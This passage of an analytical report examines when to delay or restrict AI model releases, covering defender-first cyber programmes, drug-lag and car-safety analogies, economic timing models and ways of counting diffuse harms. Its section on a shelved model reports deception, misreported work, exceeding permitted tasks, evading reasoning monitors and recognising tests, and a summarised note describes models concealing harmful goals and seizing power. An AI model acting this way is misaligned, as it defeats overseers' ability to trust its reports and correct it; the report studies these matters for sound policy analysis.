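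Much of this result follows from the assumption that the first automated cars sold are already safer than human drivers. Crashes killed more than 35,000 people in the United States in 2015. If automated cars that were 10% safer had done all the driving that year, about 3,500 fewer people would have died. Once a car is safer than the drivers it replaces, waiting can save lives only if early sales slow later progress, for instance because a few shocking crashes turn the public against automated cars.

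Crash records from driverless taxis allow a partial check. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, compared 56.7 million miles driven by its cars with human driving in the same areas and found roughly 80% fewer crashes with injuries. The company was studying its own cars. The distance was also too short to compare deaths usefully, because human drivers in the United States kill only about one person per 100 million miles. The record suggests that automated cars can meet the standard of the stricter policies. It does not test the permissive policy, because Waymo expanded gradually after years of trials.

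The driverless taxi company Cruise shows how early deployment can set a company back. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service in 2024. One case cannot show that such setbacks cause more deaths than waiting would, but an assessor should include their probability in the estimate.

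Kalra and Groves's RAND calculation assumes that the car is already safer than what it replaces, and this is where the comparison with AI is weakest. The developer of a flaw-finding model may not know whether releasing it would reduce or increase the number of successful attacks. A faulty car also harms a few people at a time, while the worst misuse of an AI model could harm a great many before anyone stopped it.

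### The drug lag

Economists studying medicines could use records of what regulators had delayed. A 1962 US law required companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman used earlier trends to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. The actual number was less than half his prediction. He found little sign that the law had mainly kept out ineffective drugs, and concluded that it had cost patients more than it saved them.

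The pharmacologist William Wardell compared countries instead of periods. He found that during the 1960s and early 1970s, many drugs reached Britain before the United States, and far more were available only in Britain than only in the United States. People came to call this difference the "drug lag".

Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries, perhaps because chemists had already made the easier discoveries. This seriously weakens Peltzman's prediction but is less of a problem for Wardell's comparison, since British and American companies drew on the same science. Another weakness of both counts is that they give a minor variation on an old drug the same weight as a cure.

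Delay also kept thalidomide out of the United States. The sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in countries that had approved it, but an American official had held up its approval because she wanted more evidence of safety. A study that counted only the useful drugs that arrived late would miss the harm she prevented. Regulators, however, have reason to give too little weight to the harm of delay, because the public blames them more readily for approving a harmful drug than for approving a useful one late.

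### The gap between internal and public models

A drug company gains little from a medicine it cannot sell, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model immediately, including to build the next one. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 note from the forecasting group AI Futures, argues that delaying only public release may therefore increase the danger.

Suppose a company finishes a better model every three months and releases each one a month later. The public is never more than one model behind. If the company starts holding each model for seven months but keeps training at the same pace, the public falls two or three models behind. If it instead stops training during the delay, the gap does not grow.

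The note mainly addresses the risk of AI systems seizing power, either for themselves or for a small group of people. According to the note, a model used inside a company for AI research will influence the goals of later models. If the first model has harmful goals, its successor may have them too, and may be capable enough to conceal them from the people testing it for release. A check before public release would then come too late. Meanwhile, outside researchers and officials would have had less chance to study the most capable systems, and the company would have gained power over everyone without access to them.

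The note tentatively recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows internal use and development. For models that can automate most AI research, it suggests releasing them publicly before using them internally for research, which is the reverse of normal practice.

The note concedes several points in favor of holding models back. Delaying public release probably reduces misuse in the near term. The note describes the effect over roughly one to five years as unclear and predicts, without confidence, that the long-term effect will be bad. Releasing a model also helps rivals, who can use it in their own research or train their systems on its answers, and the note describes this as perhaps the largest drawback of release. Delaying public release might also make it politically easier to delay internal use later.

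The danger also varies with the capability. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than hacking, but a developer can more easily refuse dangerous requests about biology than about hacking without obstructing defenders. That favours releasing a model with biological safeguards over withholding it entirely, provided the safeguards work.

The case for holding back a model is strongest when misuse by outsiders is the main danger and someone can finish a useful defence within weeks or months. The note favoured releasing Anthropic's Mythos soon after training, on the grounds that the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. But much smaller harms can also justify a short delay. If two months of repairs would keep 50 clinics open, the assessor has to include that benefit in the estimate.

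Nobody has measured how a wider gap between internal and public models affects the chance of an AI seizing power, and the argument depends heavily on harmful goals passing from one model to the next. The narrower claim that unreleased models can do serious damage is better supported because of the break-in at Hugging Face. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, calls for safeguards on risky uses of advanced models out of public view. An assessor can still track the gap by comparing the best internal model with the best public one on the same tests each month.

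### Economic models of timing

Several formal models address how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might be disastrous. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) consider a society that learns about the danger over time. Charles Jones (2024) considers AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what launch date for AI far more capable than humans would most benefit people alive today. The table compares these with the speed-limit model.

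| Model | What waiting brings | What waiting costs | Result | Most influential assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Knowledge of the danger | Productivity | Adopt gradually | Greater productivity brings greater damage |
| Jones | Less exposure to extinction risk | Growth and perhaps longer lives | Anything from long use to very little | How quickly extra income loses its value |
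| Bostrom | Safer technology and test results | Deaths from age and disease | Often a delay of months or a few years | Only people alive now count, and success greatly extends their lives |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Knowledge, and time to build protection | Earlier gains | A cap that changes with the evidence | Nobody can reverse an expansion |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if its possible damage is large and grows in proportion to its productivity, because more is at stake if it proves harmful. Private firms adopt it too quickly when they don't bear all the damage. But Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that people in this model learn only by waiting. If most learning came from use, slow adoption would also slow the learning that is supposed to justify it.

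Jones's model includes no such learning. The yearly risk stays the same, so he asks how long to use the AI before stopping. At a risk of 1% a year, 40 years of use would carry a 33% chance of extinction. Whether growth could justify that risk depends on how much people value extra income once they are comfortable. If extra income quickly loses its value, they gain little from growth compared with what they could lose. The answer changes if AI also reduces deaths from disease, because people could then gain longer lives as well as more income. Bostrom notes that this greatly increases the acceptable risk in Jones's model.

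Bostrom's estimate also depends on people living longer. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful launch would extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only choices are to launch now or never, launching increases average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33% (1 − 40/60).

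He then adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. In his model, about 2.5% of the population dies each year from other causes. When the risk of catastrophe is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by about 2 percentage points (2.5% of the 80% chance of success). This is the same comparison as in the monthly example, with deaths from age and disease as the harm from waiting.

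Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because a short wait removes most of the danger, and very slow progress does too because even a long wait removes little. The best delay is usually longer if people care less about distant years or are unwilling to gamble with the years they already have. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of his scenarios, people do best by developing the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before launching it. If safety tests are available, the best plan is to launch sooner after repeated passes and later after repeated failures. He warns that poorly run pauses could do more harm than good.

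These conclusions depend on leaving out future generations. In a 2003 paper that counted future people, Bostrom showed that even very long delays could be best if they reduced the risk of extinction. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he cautions that the paper omits factors important to an overall judgment. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The calculation justifies that position only if one also accepts leaving out future generations.

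These models can help a developer identify which facts to look for when deciding whether to hold back a flaw-finding AI system for three months, above all how quickly the risk is falling and whether it would fall faster with the system in use. They can't settle the decision, since lifespans of 1,400 years have no bearing on it and the yearly risk of human extinction has little bearing.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

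In a recent example, internal tests changed the release plan for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had intended to release the model in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not, because the model had failed to meet the company's safety standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform.

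One improvement was that the model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when work became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. A plausible reason is that a model that persists through obstacles can finish more work but may also ignore an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after it announced the decision. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. Customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an improved Astra than they would have with an October release. They could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so they missed only a few weeks of the new model's improvements. That is a small loss for most users, though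 OpenAI may have lost some business to Anthropic.

The benefit of delay is harder to establish. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring.

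Inaccurate reporting was one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so the delay does not seem to have fully fixed it. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so the new model may still be much better than the shelved one. OpenAI also strengthened its monitoring and the containment of models during training and evaluation, and it limited the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a smaller group of approved users. These measures can reduce harm even if the model's behaviour has improved little.

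The decision was reasonable given what OpenAI knew in September. The tests had found a fault that mattered for a model designed to work with little supervision, and customers already had a fairly good substitute. To find out how much the delay achieved, OpenAI could run the same tests on GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and publish the results side by side. It could also disclose whether its staff kept using the shelved model during those 50 days.

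## Working out whom a restriction holds back

A developer that withholds a model delays only the people who can't get the same capability elsewhere. A spy agency that has built or stolen a comparable model isn't delayed, while a volunteer maintainer may have to wait years. Commey built his model of release decisions around this difference, and an assessor can use it to work out which groups a restriction holds back and for how long.

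The model has three groups. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to pursue a substitute when a developer shuts them out. Casual attackers lack those means and act mainly when a tool is easy to get. Scattered defenders are the many maintainers and organisations that protect software, often with local knowledge that a central team lacks. They can also look for substitutes, but many have fewer ways to get one than a state agency.

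### How quickly each group finds a substitute

Commey assumes that a group without a substitute is equally likely to find one in any month, however long it has searched. He expresses this as a yearly rate, and the average wait in years is 1 divided by the rate. In his illustrative baseline, the rate is 0.95 for skilled attackers, who wait about 12.6 months on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who wait about 17 months. The rate for casual attackers is close to zero.

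An assessor can calculate a group's rate by adding the rates for its separate routes. Suppose the attackers' rate of 0.95 consists of 0.10 for theft of the weights, 0.25 for access bought through intermediaries and 0.60 for rival models. Perfect security against theft would lower the total to 0.85 and lengthen the average wait from 12.6 months to 14.1. The developer could not claim that guarding the weights kept the capability from attackers for long, though it would still have other reasons to guard them.

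The model also assumes that the groups find substitutes independently. This assumption fails for open-weight releases, which reach everyone on the same day. When Z.ai published GLM 5.2, attackers and defenders could download it at the same time, and any lead depended on who had the hardware and staff to use it.

### What restriction takes from each group

To compare the groups over time, Commey discounts the future at a rate of 0.35 a year, so a year of access counts for less the later it comes. Permanent access starting today is worth 1 / 0.35, or about 2.86 discounted years. A group that has to find a substitute first gets less:

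discounted access time = rate / [0.35 × (rate + 0.35)]

| Group | Rate | Access time under restriction | Access time lost compared with immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 0.95 | 2.09 | 0.77 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.90 | 0.95 |

Restriction delays both groups, but defenders lose more access on average, which gives skilled attackers an advantage of about 0.18 discounted years. The discount rate affects the size of this advantage but not its direction, because the group that finds substitutes at the higher rate always loses less access on average. With the baseline rates, defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

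The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. In Commey's example, attackers find them at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. After a year, attackers have an 82% chance of still lacking a substitute, and defenders have a 22% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, release adds 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders.

How useful the model is to a group can matter more than how quickly that group finds a substitute. In the baseline, the model is worth slightly more to a skilled attacker (1.10) than to a defender (0.95). Multiplying each value by the group's chance of still lacking a substitute gives the benefit that release adds, which is 0.87 for attackers and 0.80 for defenders at three months, but 0.43 for attackers and 0.47 for defenders at one year. Defenders begin to gain more than attackers at about seven months, so two assessors with the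 same inputs could disagree about whom release helps more because they chose different horizons.

### Why restriction can still be right

An advantage for skilled attackers isn't enough reason to release a model, because a restriction also keeps it from casual attackers. Casual attackers have almost no substitutes, so release gives them nearly the full capability over any time horizon. Releasing open weights also risks a loss that nobody can reverse.

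The scores from Commey's baseline combine all of these effects. The table below separates them, using his formulas and inputs. Higher totals are better.

| Component | Controlled access | Open weights with safeguards | Open weights with minimal restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General benefits | 0.23 | 0.97 | 1.14 |
| Harm from skilled attackers, after defence | −1.62 | −1.03 | −0.81 |
| Casual misuse | −0.07 | −0.67 | −1.77 |
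| Irreversible loss | 0 | −0.38 | −0.52 |
| Total | −1.46 | −1.11 | −1.96 |

In the baseline, open weights with safeguards come out 0.35 ahead of controlled access, but only because of general benefits such as privacy, competition and local control. They reduce the harm from skilled attackers by 0.59, because many more defenders can use the model, but they add 0.60 of casual misuse and 0.38 of irreversible loss. If we count only the harms, controlled access comes out ahead by about 0.40, so the baseline is not evidence that open weights improve security.

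Open weights with safeguards would also lose their lead to controlled access if casual misuse did about 58% more harm than in the baseline, or if the irreversible loss were roughly twice as large. Early access for selected defenders, followed by release, could still do better than both.

The two right-hand columns show why a developer might include safeguards that skilled users can remove. Commey assumes that skilled attackers remove them immediately, but that they deter 62% of casual misuse. The safeguards also make defenders 13% less effective. In the baseline, the deterrence outweighs the loss to defenders, but it would not for a capability that defenders depend on and casual attackers hardly use.

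In a simpler version of the model, Commey calculates how fast skilled attackers must find substitutes for release to be better than control. Let x be control's advantage over release if these attackers could never find a substitute, divided by the harm they would do if they had the model from the start. The threshold rate is 0.35 × x / (1 − x) per year. Release is better once their average wait for a substitute falls below about 23 months if x is 0.6, or about 9 months if x is 0.8. Casual misuse and irreversible loss both raise x. Once x reaches 1, control is better however quickly skilled attackers find a substitute.

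### The chance that chosen defenders get ahead

Defender-first release is an attempt to keep the model from casual attackers while some defenders prepare. Commey counts the head start as real only if a chosen defender has protection in place before skilled attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of this is

m / (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

where m is the rate at which chosen defenders deploy protection, s is the rate at which skilled attackers find a substitute, and t is the length of the early-access period in years. The first part is the chance that the defender beats the attacker if the period never ends. The second reduces that chance to allow for the deadline.

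| Early-access period | Baseline (m = 2.5, s = 0.95) | Slow defenders, fast attackers (m = 0.5, s = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| No end | 72% | 11% |

In the baseline, chosen defenders take about five months on average to deploy protection. In the other case, they average two years and attackers average three months to find a substitute, so even with an unlimited period, defenders have only a one-in-nine chance of deploying protection before attackers find a substitute.

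Faster work can help more than extra time. If the baseline defenders worked twice as fast, their chance of success in a three-month period would rise from 42% to 65%. At their original speed, they would need about eight months to reach 65%, and everyone else would wait five months longer for the model.

The formula describes one typical chosen defender, so the assessor also has to consider how much software the chosen defenders maintain. If each has a 70% chance of success and together they maintain 60% of the programs that hospitals use, about 42% of those programs will be protected in time. The true figure may be lower because the formula leaves out faulty repairs and leaks from the chosen group.

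A defender-first period can be worthwhile even if the head start fails, because it postpones casual misuse and irreversible loss. This helps explain why a defender-first period of 1.72 years scores best in the baseline. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

### Why the policy shares are not probabilities

Because the baseline is only an illustration, Commey also compared the four policies across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, spread evenly over ranges he chose. He then repeated the comparison with narrower and wider ranges.

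| Policy | Share of wins, main ranges | Narrower ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | Largest share | 33.4% |
| Defender-first, then release | 31.3% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 7.7% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 0.5% | 10.6% |

The 43.6% is the share of Commey's combinations in which open weights with safeguards came out best. It is not the probability that this policy is best, because the combinations take no account of which conditions are likely. Suppose an engineer tests a hospital's design against 100 earthquakes, spaced evenly from magnitude 1 to magnitude 9, and the building collapses in 30 of them. The hospital does not have a 30% chance of collapsing in the next earthquake, because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. The share also depends on the ranges chosen.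 Controlled access came out best in four times as large a share of combinations with the wide ranges as with the narrow ones, although nothing about the world had changed.

Defender-first release did best in 642 combinations, but in 118 of those its margin was less than 0.01 units, which is effectively a tie.

The exercise is more useful for showing which inputs deserve attention. Controlled access was the best option in 25.3% of the combinations in the quarter with the slowest attackers and 12.9% in the quarter with the fastest. It was the best option in only 2.5% in the quarter with the least casual misuse, but 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Over the ranges tested, the amount of casual misuse affected the case for control more than attackers' speed did, although public debate about restriction often concerns whether foreign states already have the capability.

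### Six inputs that nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that a real decision would require and that remain unmeasured. The right-hand column gives the nearest evidence available.

| Unmeasured input | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| How long skilled attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route | How far open-weight models trail closed ones on tests |
| How long different defenders take, and what they pay, to get a substitute they can legally use | Single cases, such as Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 |
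| How long it takes to turn access into tested, installed protection | Counts of repaired flaws, which don't show who installed the repairs |
| How many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do | None that separates them from other attackers |
| How much extra defence comes from wider participation, and how cheaply each side turns capability into results | Counts of flaws that companies repair in their own code |
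| How often safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive evidence can stay with the defender | Hugging Face's account of refusals, which gives no rate |

The fourth gap is the most serious because casual misuse affects the result so much. Hired testers could show how often people with little hacking experience would succeed with the model, but not how many would try.

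### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The best-documented defender-first programme is Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and said that more than 40 other organisations would also have access. The company's later *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described the purpose as giving defenders "a window of time" before similar models became generally available or reached malicious people.

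Anthropic chose a small number of partners whose software reaches many people, but the first group included few organisations from power, water or healthcare. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, partly to fill those gaps. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. About 200 partners had the most advanced tools at that point, but the company acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them.

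According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws in the first month that they or Anthropic considered serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that Opus 4.6, the best public Claude model a few months earlier, was not an adequate substitute for the restricted model.

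Repairs to open-source software came much more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and reported flaws to the projects' maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the count for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives it for November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
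| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws repaired doubled, but the backlog tripled. A longer queue of possible flaws was still waiting to be checked. Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them, confirming 94% of those as real. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write repairs.

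These counts may overstate or understate how many flaws still pose a risk. Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, and they may reasonably decide that a minor one isn't worth fixing. Some reports were sent unchecked and may be false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November totals exclude many duplicate reports, so the May figures may be slightly too high by comparison. But Anthropic counts a flaw as repaired once the maintainers release a fix, even if hospitals and companies have not installed it.

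Anthropic also reported that maintainers took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw. At the time, they had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The average presumably covers just the completed repairs, so it is little help in estimating how long the rest will take.

Companies repaired their own software faster than open-source projects did. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans code and suggests repairs, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies being able to change their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The comparison supports wider access, since a somewhat weaker model used by the code's owners may lead to more repairs than a stronger one used to report flaws to overworked volunteers.

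Commey's defender-first policy ends with open weights, whereas Anthropic moved from Glasswing towards hosted access with safeguards. In June it released Fable 5, which blocks hacking requests, although a government order soon suspended the model for almost three weeks. In August it let Mythos 5 scan code for Claude Security's business customers, who receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't give the model other instructions. Anthropic can therefore still withdraw access, so much of the irreversible loss in Commey's calculation doesn't apply.

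The model has no separate score for a hosted service that anyone can use. Commey puts all hosted and gated access under "controlled access" and assumes it reaches few defenders. This is the model's most important omission for a developer choosing between Glasswing and something like Fable 5. An assessor could add a fifth policy with wide reach, some casual misuse by people who evade the safeguards, and little irreversible loss.

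### OpenAI's wider circle of defenders

A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme based on a different principle. The programme, introduced in February, gives people who prove their identity access to models that refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that having one central party choose which people may protect themselves would be neither workable nor right.

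OpenAI also kept its least restricted models for a smaller group. By May it offered three levels of access, which *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a publicly known flaw. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refuses to write code that exploits the flaw and offers help with detection and repair instead. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the code but will not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is available only to specially vetted users, will do both.

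In Commey's terms, OpenAI chose more reach and accepted a higher chance that an attacker would pass the checks. That makes sense if most of the benefit comes from many people repairing their own software, but not if a single dishonest user could do enormous damage. The launch policies aren't a fair test of the two approaches because the models differed. OpenAI first widened access with a version of GPT-5.4, while the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, identified Mythos Preview and the later GPT-5.5 as unusually large advances in hacking ability. As The Standard noted, OpenAI did not name its partners, so outsiders could not check which software they covered.

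The two companies' policies have since become more alike. In October, Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Security professionals on any paid plan can apply, and existing Glasswing members moved into one of the levels.

### How long the head start lasts

The value of both programmes depends on how soon attackers can get similar capabilities without them. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

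The shorter tasks are better evidence than the simulated networks, because the institute had only a few networks and none had active defenders. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model.

*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) concludes that restriction leaves defenders worse off. Saxe argues that attackers already have open-weight models that are only a few months behind, and will avoid closed models because the companies monitor them. He therefore wants companies to offer their best hacking models widely as hosted services, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. His argument is strong for skilled attackers but weaker for casual ones, who may not know how to run an open-weight model and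 may risk using a hosted one.

The estimate of four to seven months may also be too short for Mythos Preview. AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones released up to February 2026, and warned that the results might not predict how soon open-weight models would match the advances made in April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, in which Kimi K3 outperformed GLM 5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

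The lag between release dates can differ from the time an attacker needs to obtain a substitute, since an attacker might steal a model sooner or take months to put a published one to use. The lag still allows a rough test of Glasswing's head start. If skilled attackers wait four to seven months on average, their yearly rate is between 1.7 and 3. Between May and November, maintainers repaired 532 flaws from a backlog that averaged about 3,000, a yearly rate of about 0.4.

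With those figures, a typical reported flaw in open-source software has an 11% to 17% chance of being repaired within a year and before skilled attackers catch up. If attackers need a full year on average, the chance rises only to about 22%. It is probably better for the most serious flaws, which maintainers have reason to repair first, and much better for companies such as Mozilla that repair their own code. It is worse for a clinic that is slow to install the repair.

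Keeping the model private for longer would hardly help these projects. With attackers waiting four to seven months, even keeping it private indefinitely would raise the chance of a timely repair only to between 12% and 19%. Doubling the speed of repair would raise it to between 21% and 29% within a year. At launch, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In August it added $35 million in credits, partly for repairing flaws in widely used projects. The estimate is a reason to put a larger share into repair from the start, including money for maintainers' time, which credits cannot buy.

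## Weighing harms that are spread thin or never seen

Closed clinics and unrepaired flaws are fairly easy to count once an assessor knows where to look. Other harms are harder because each person loses very little or nobody records the loss. Assessors often confuse four such cases, each of which needs its own method.

| Case | Example | What records show | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses to many people | A safeguard wastes three minutes of each user's week | Few complaints | Add up the losses, then check who bears them |
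| A small risk of a large loss | A model might help somebody start an epidemic | Usually nothing until it happens | Multiply probability by size, and report the worst case separately |
| Harms that go unreported | A chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, and nobody tells the developer | A fraction of the cases | Estimate the fraction |
| Benefits that never arrive | A volunteer without access misses a flaw | Nothing | Compare similar people with and without access |

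A regulator that receives ten complaints about a chatbot's medical advice needs to know what share of injured patients complain before it can estimate the total harm. If a few patients were seriously harmed and most of them never complained, treating the complaints as minor annoyances and multiplying them by the number of users would produce a meaningless total.

### Adding up small losses

Suppose a safety classifier blocks harmless requests so often that each of a model's 20 million users loses three minutes a week rewording them. Together they lose a million hours a week. Someone with 40 years to live who is awake for 16 hours a day has about 234,000 waking hours left, so the weekly loss equals the remaining waking time of about four such people.

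An assessor should first check how the loss is distributed. An average loss of three minutes a week could mean that everybody loses three minutes, or that 1% of users lose five hours each and the rest lose nothing. In the second case, 200,000 people, perhaps mostly security staff, lose more than half a working day every week.

Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument against ignoring a loss because it is small for everyone in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom tortures his own victim by turning a dial a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference that the victim can feel, but together the turns cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns every victim's dial once. The victims suffer exactly as before, although no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that the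 torturers still act wrongly, because of what they do together.

Shelly Kagan objected in 2011 that such a case is impossible. He argued that if no turn changed how a victim felt, the victim could not end up in agony, so some turns must make a difference and each torturer risks making one of those turns. Julia Nefsky replied that he had not ruled such cases out. Both positions support counting the combined effect. For example, a developer might add 60 checks to its model, each delaying a user by three seconds a week. Each check's team can truthfully say that nobody will notice it, but together the checks take three minutes a week.

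Another question is whether many small losses can together outweigh grave harm to a few people. T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that they can't. In his example, an accident at a television station has trapped a worker, Jones, who is receiving painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they should do so at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's. By the same reasoning, no number of users losing three minutes each could outweigh the death of one hospital patient.

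Alastair Norcross had attacked this kind of view in 1997, pointing out that a much lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people think it acceptable to keep the higher one for convenience. A defender of Scanlon can answer that each driver accepts a tiny risk in return for a benefit, whereas Jones is in agony for other people's entertainment. That answer is less helpful to a developer whose model might endanger patients who never use it.

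Norcross also argued by small steps. Enough people losing a leg might be worse than one death, enough people losing a finger might be worse than one lost leg, and so on down to lost minutes. Anyone who accepts every step must accept that enough lost minutes are worse than a death. Alex Voorhoeve (2014) defended a middle position, in which weaker claims count against a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength. Many lost legs could then outweigh a death, but no number of lost minutes could. The drawbacks are that somebody has to decide how close is close enough, and that adding a third option can change which of the other two is better.

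An assessor can report the total loss and the largest loss to any one person separately, then check whether the choice between options depends on how the two are weighed against each other. Often it won't, because the option that wastes the most time may also put the most patients at risk. If the choice does depend on the weighing, the decision-maker should explain how it weighed them, since a combined score would hide that judgement.

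### Small risks of a large loss

A small risk to each of many people is different from a small loss to each. If 20 million users each face an independent one-in-ten-million risk of dying from a chatbot's bad medical advice, the expected number of deaths is two, and there is an 86% chance that at least one person dies.

Now suppose instead that the model has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a disaster that kills all 20 million. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same, but in almost every case nobody dies. Deaths from bad advice would probably leave some trace in hospital records, whereas the risk of a disaster would leave none unless the disaster happened.

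A record without disasters is weak evidence that the risk of one is low. If developers release 20 models and none causes a disaster, the risk per release could still be as high as 14%, since at that level all 20 releases would avoid disaster about 5% of the time.

### Two ways to estimate unreported harm

The simplest way to account for unreported harm is to estimate the total number of incidents by dividing the number of reports by the share of incidents that people report. If people have reported 60 incidents, and between 5% and 20% of incidents lead to a report, the total is between 300 (60 / 0.20) and 1,200 (60 / 0.05). The assessor should enter the whole range, because a single figure such as 600 would suggest that someone had measured the reporting rate.

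If two independent databases cover the same kind of incident, the assessor can estimate the total without knowing the reporting rate. Suppose database A holds 80 incidents, database B holds 50, and 10 appear in both. A has caught 10 of B's 50 incidents, or 20%. If A catches 20% of all incidents, its 80 entries imply a total of 400. The general formula is

estimated total = entries in A × entries in B / entries in both

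The two databases together hold 120 different incidents (80 + 50 − 10) out of an estimated 400 (80 × 50 ÷ 10), so about 280 are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They mark some animals, release them and see how many of the marked ones turn up in a later catch.

The estimate is too low if the editors of one database copy from the other. If B's editors copy another 30 incidents from A, B grows to 80 entries and the overlap to 40. The formula then gives 160 (80 × 80 / 40), although the true number hasn't changed. The estimate can also be too low if the editors never copy but read the same newspapers, because a famous incident is likely to appear in both databases and an obscure one in neither.

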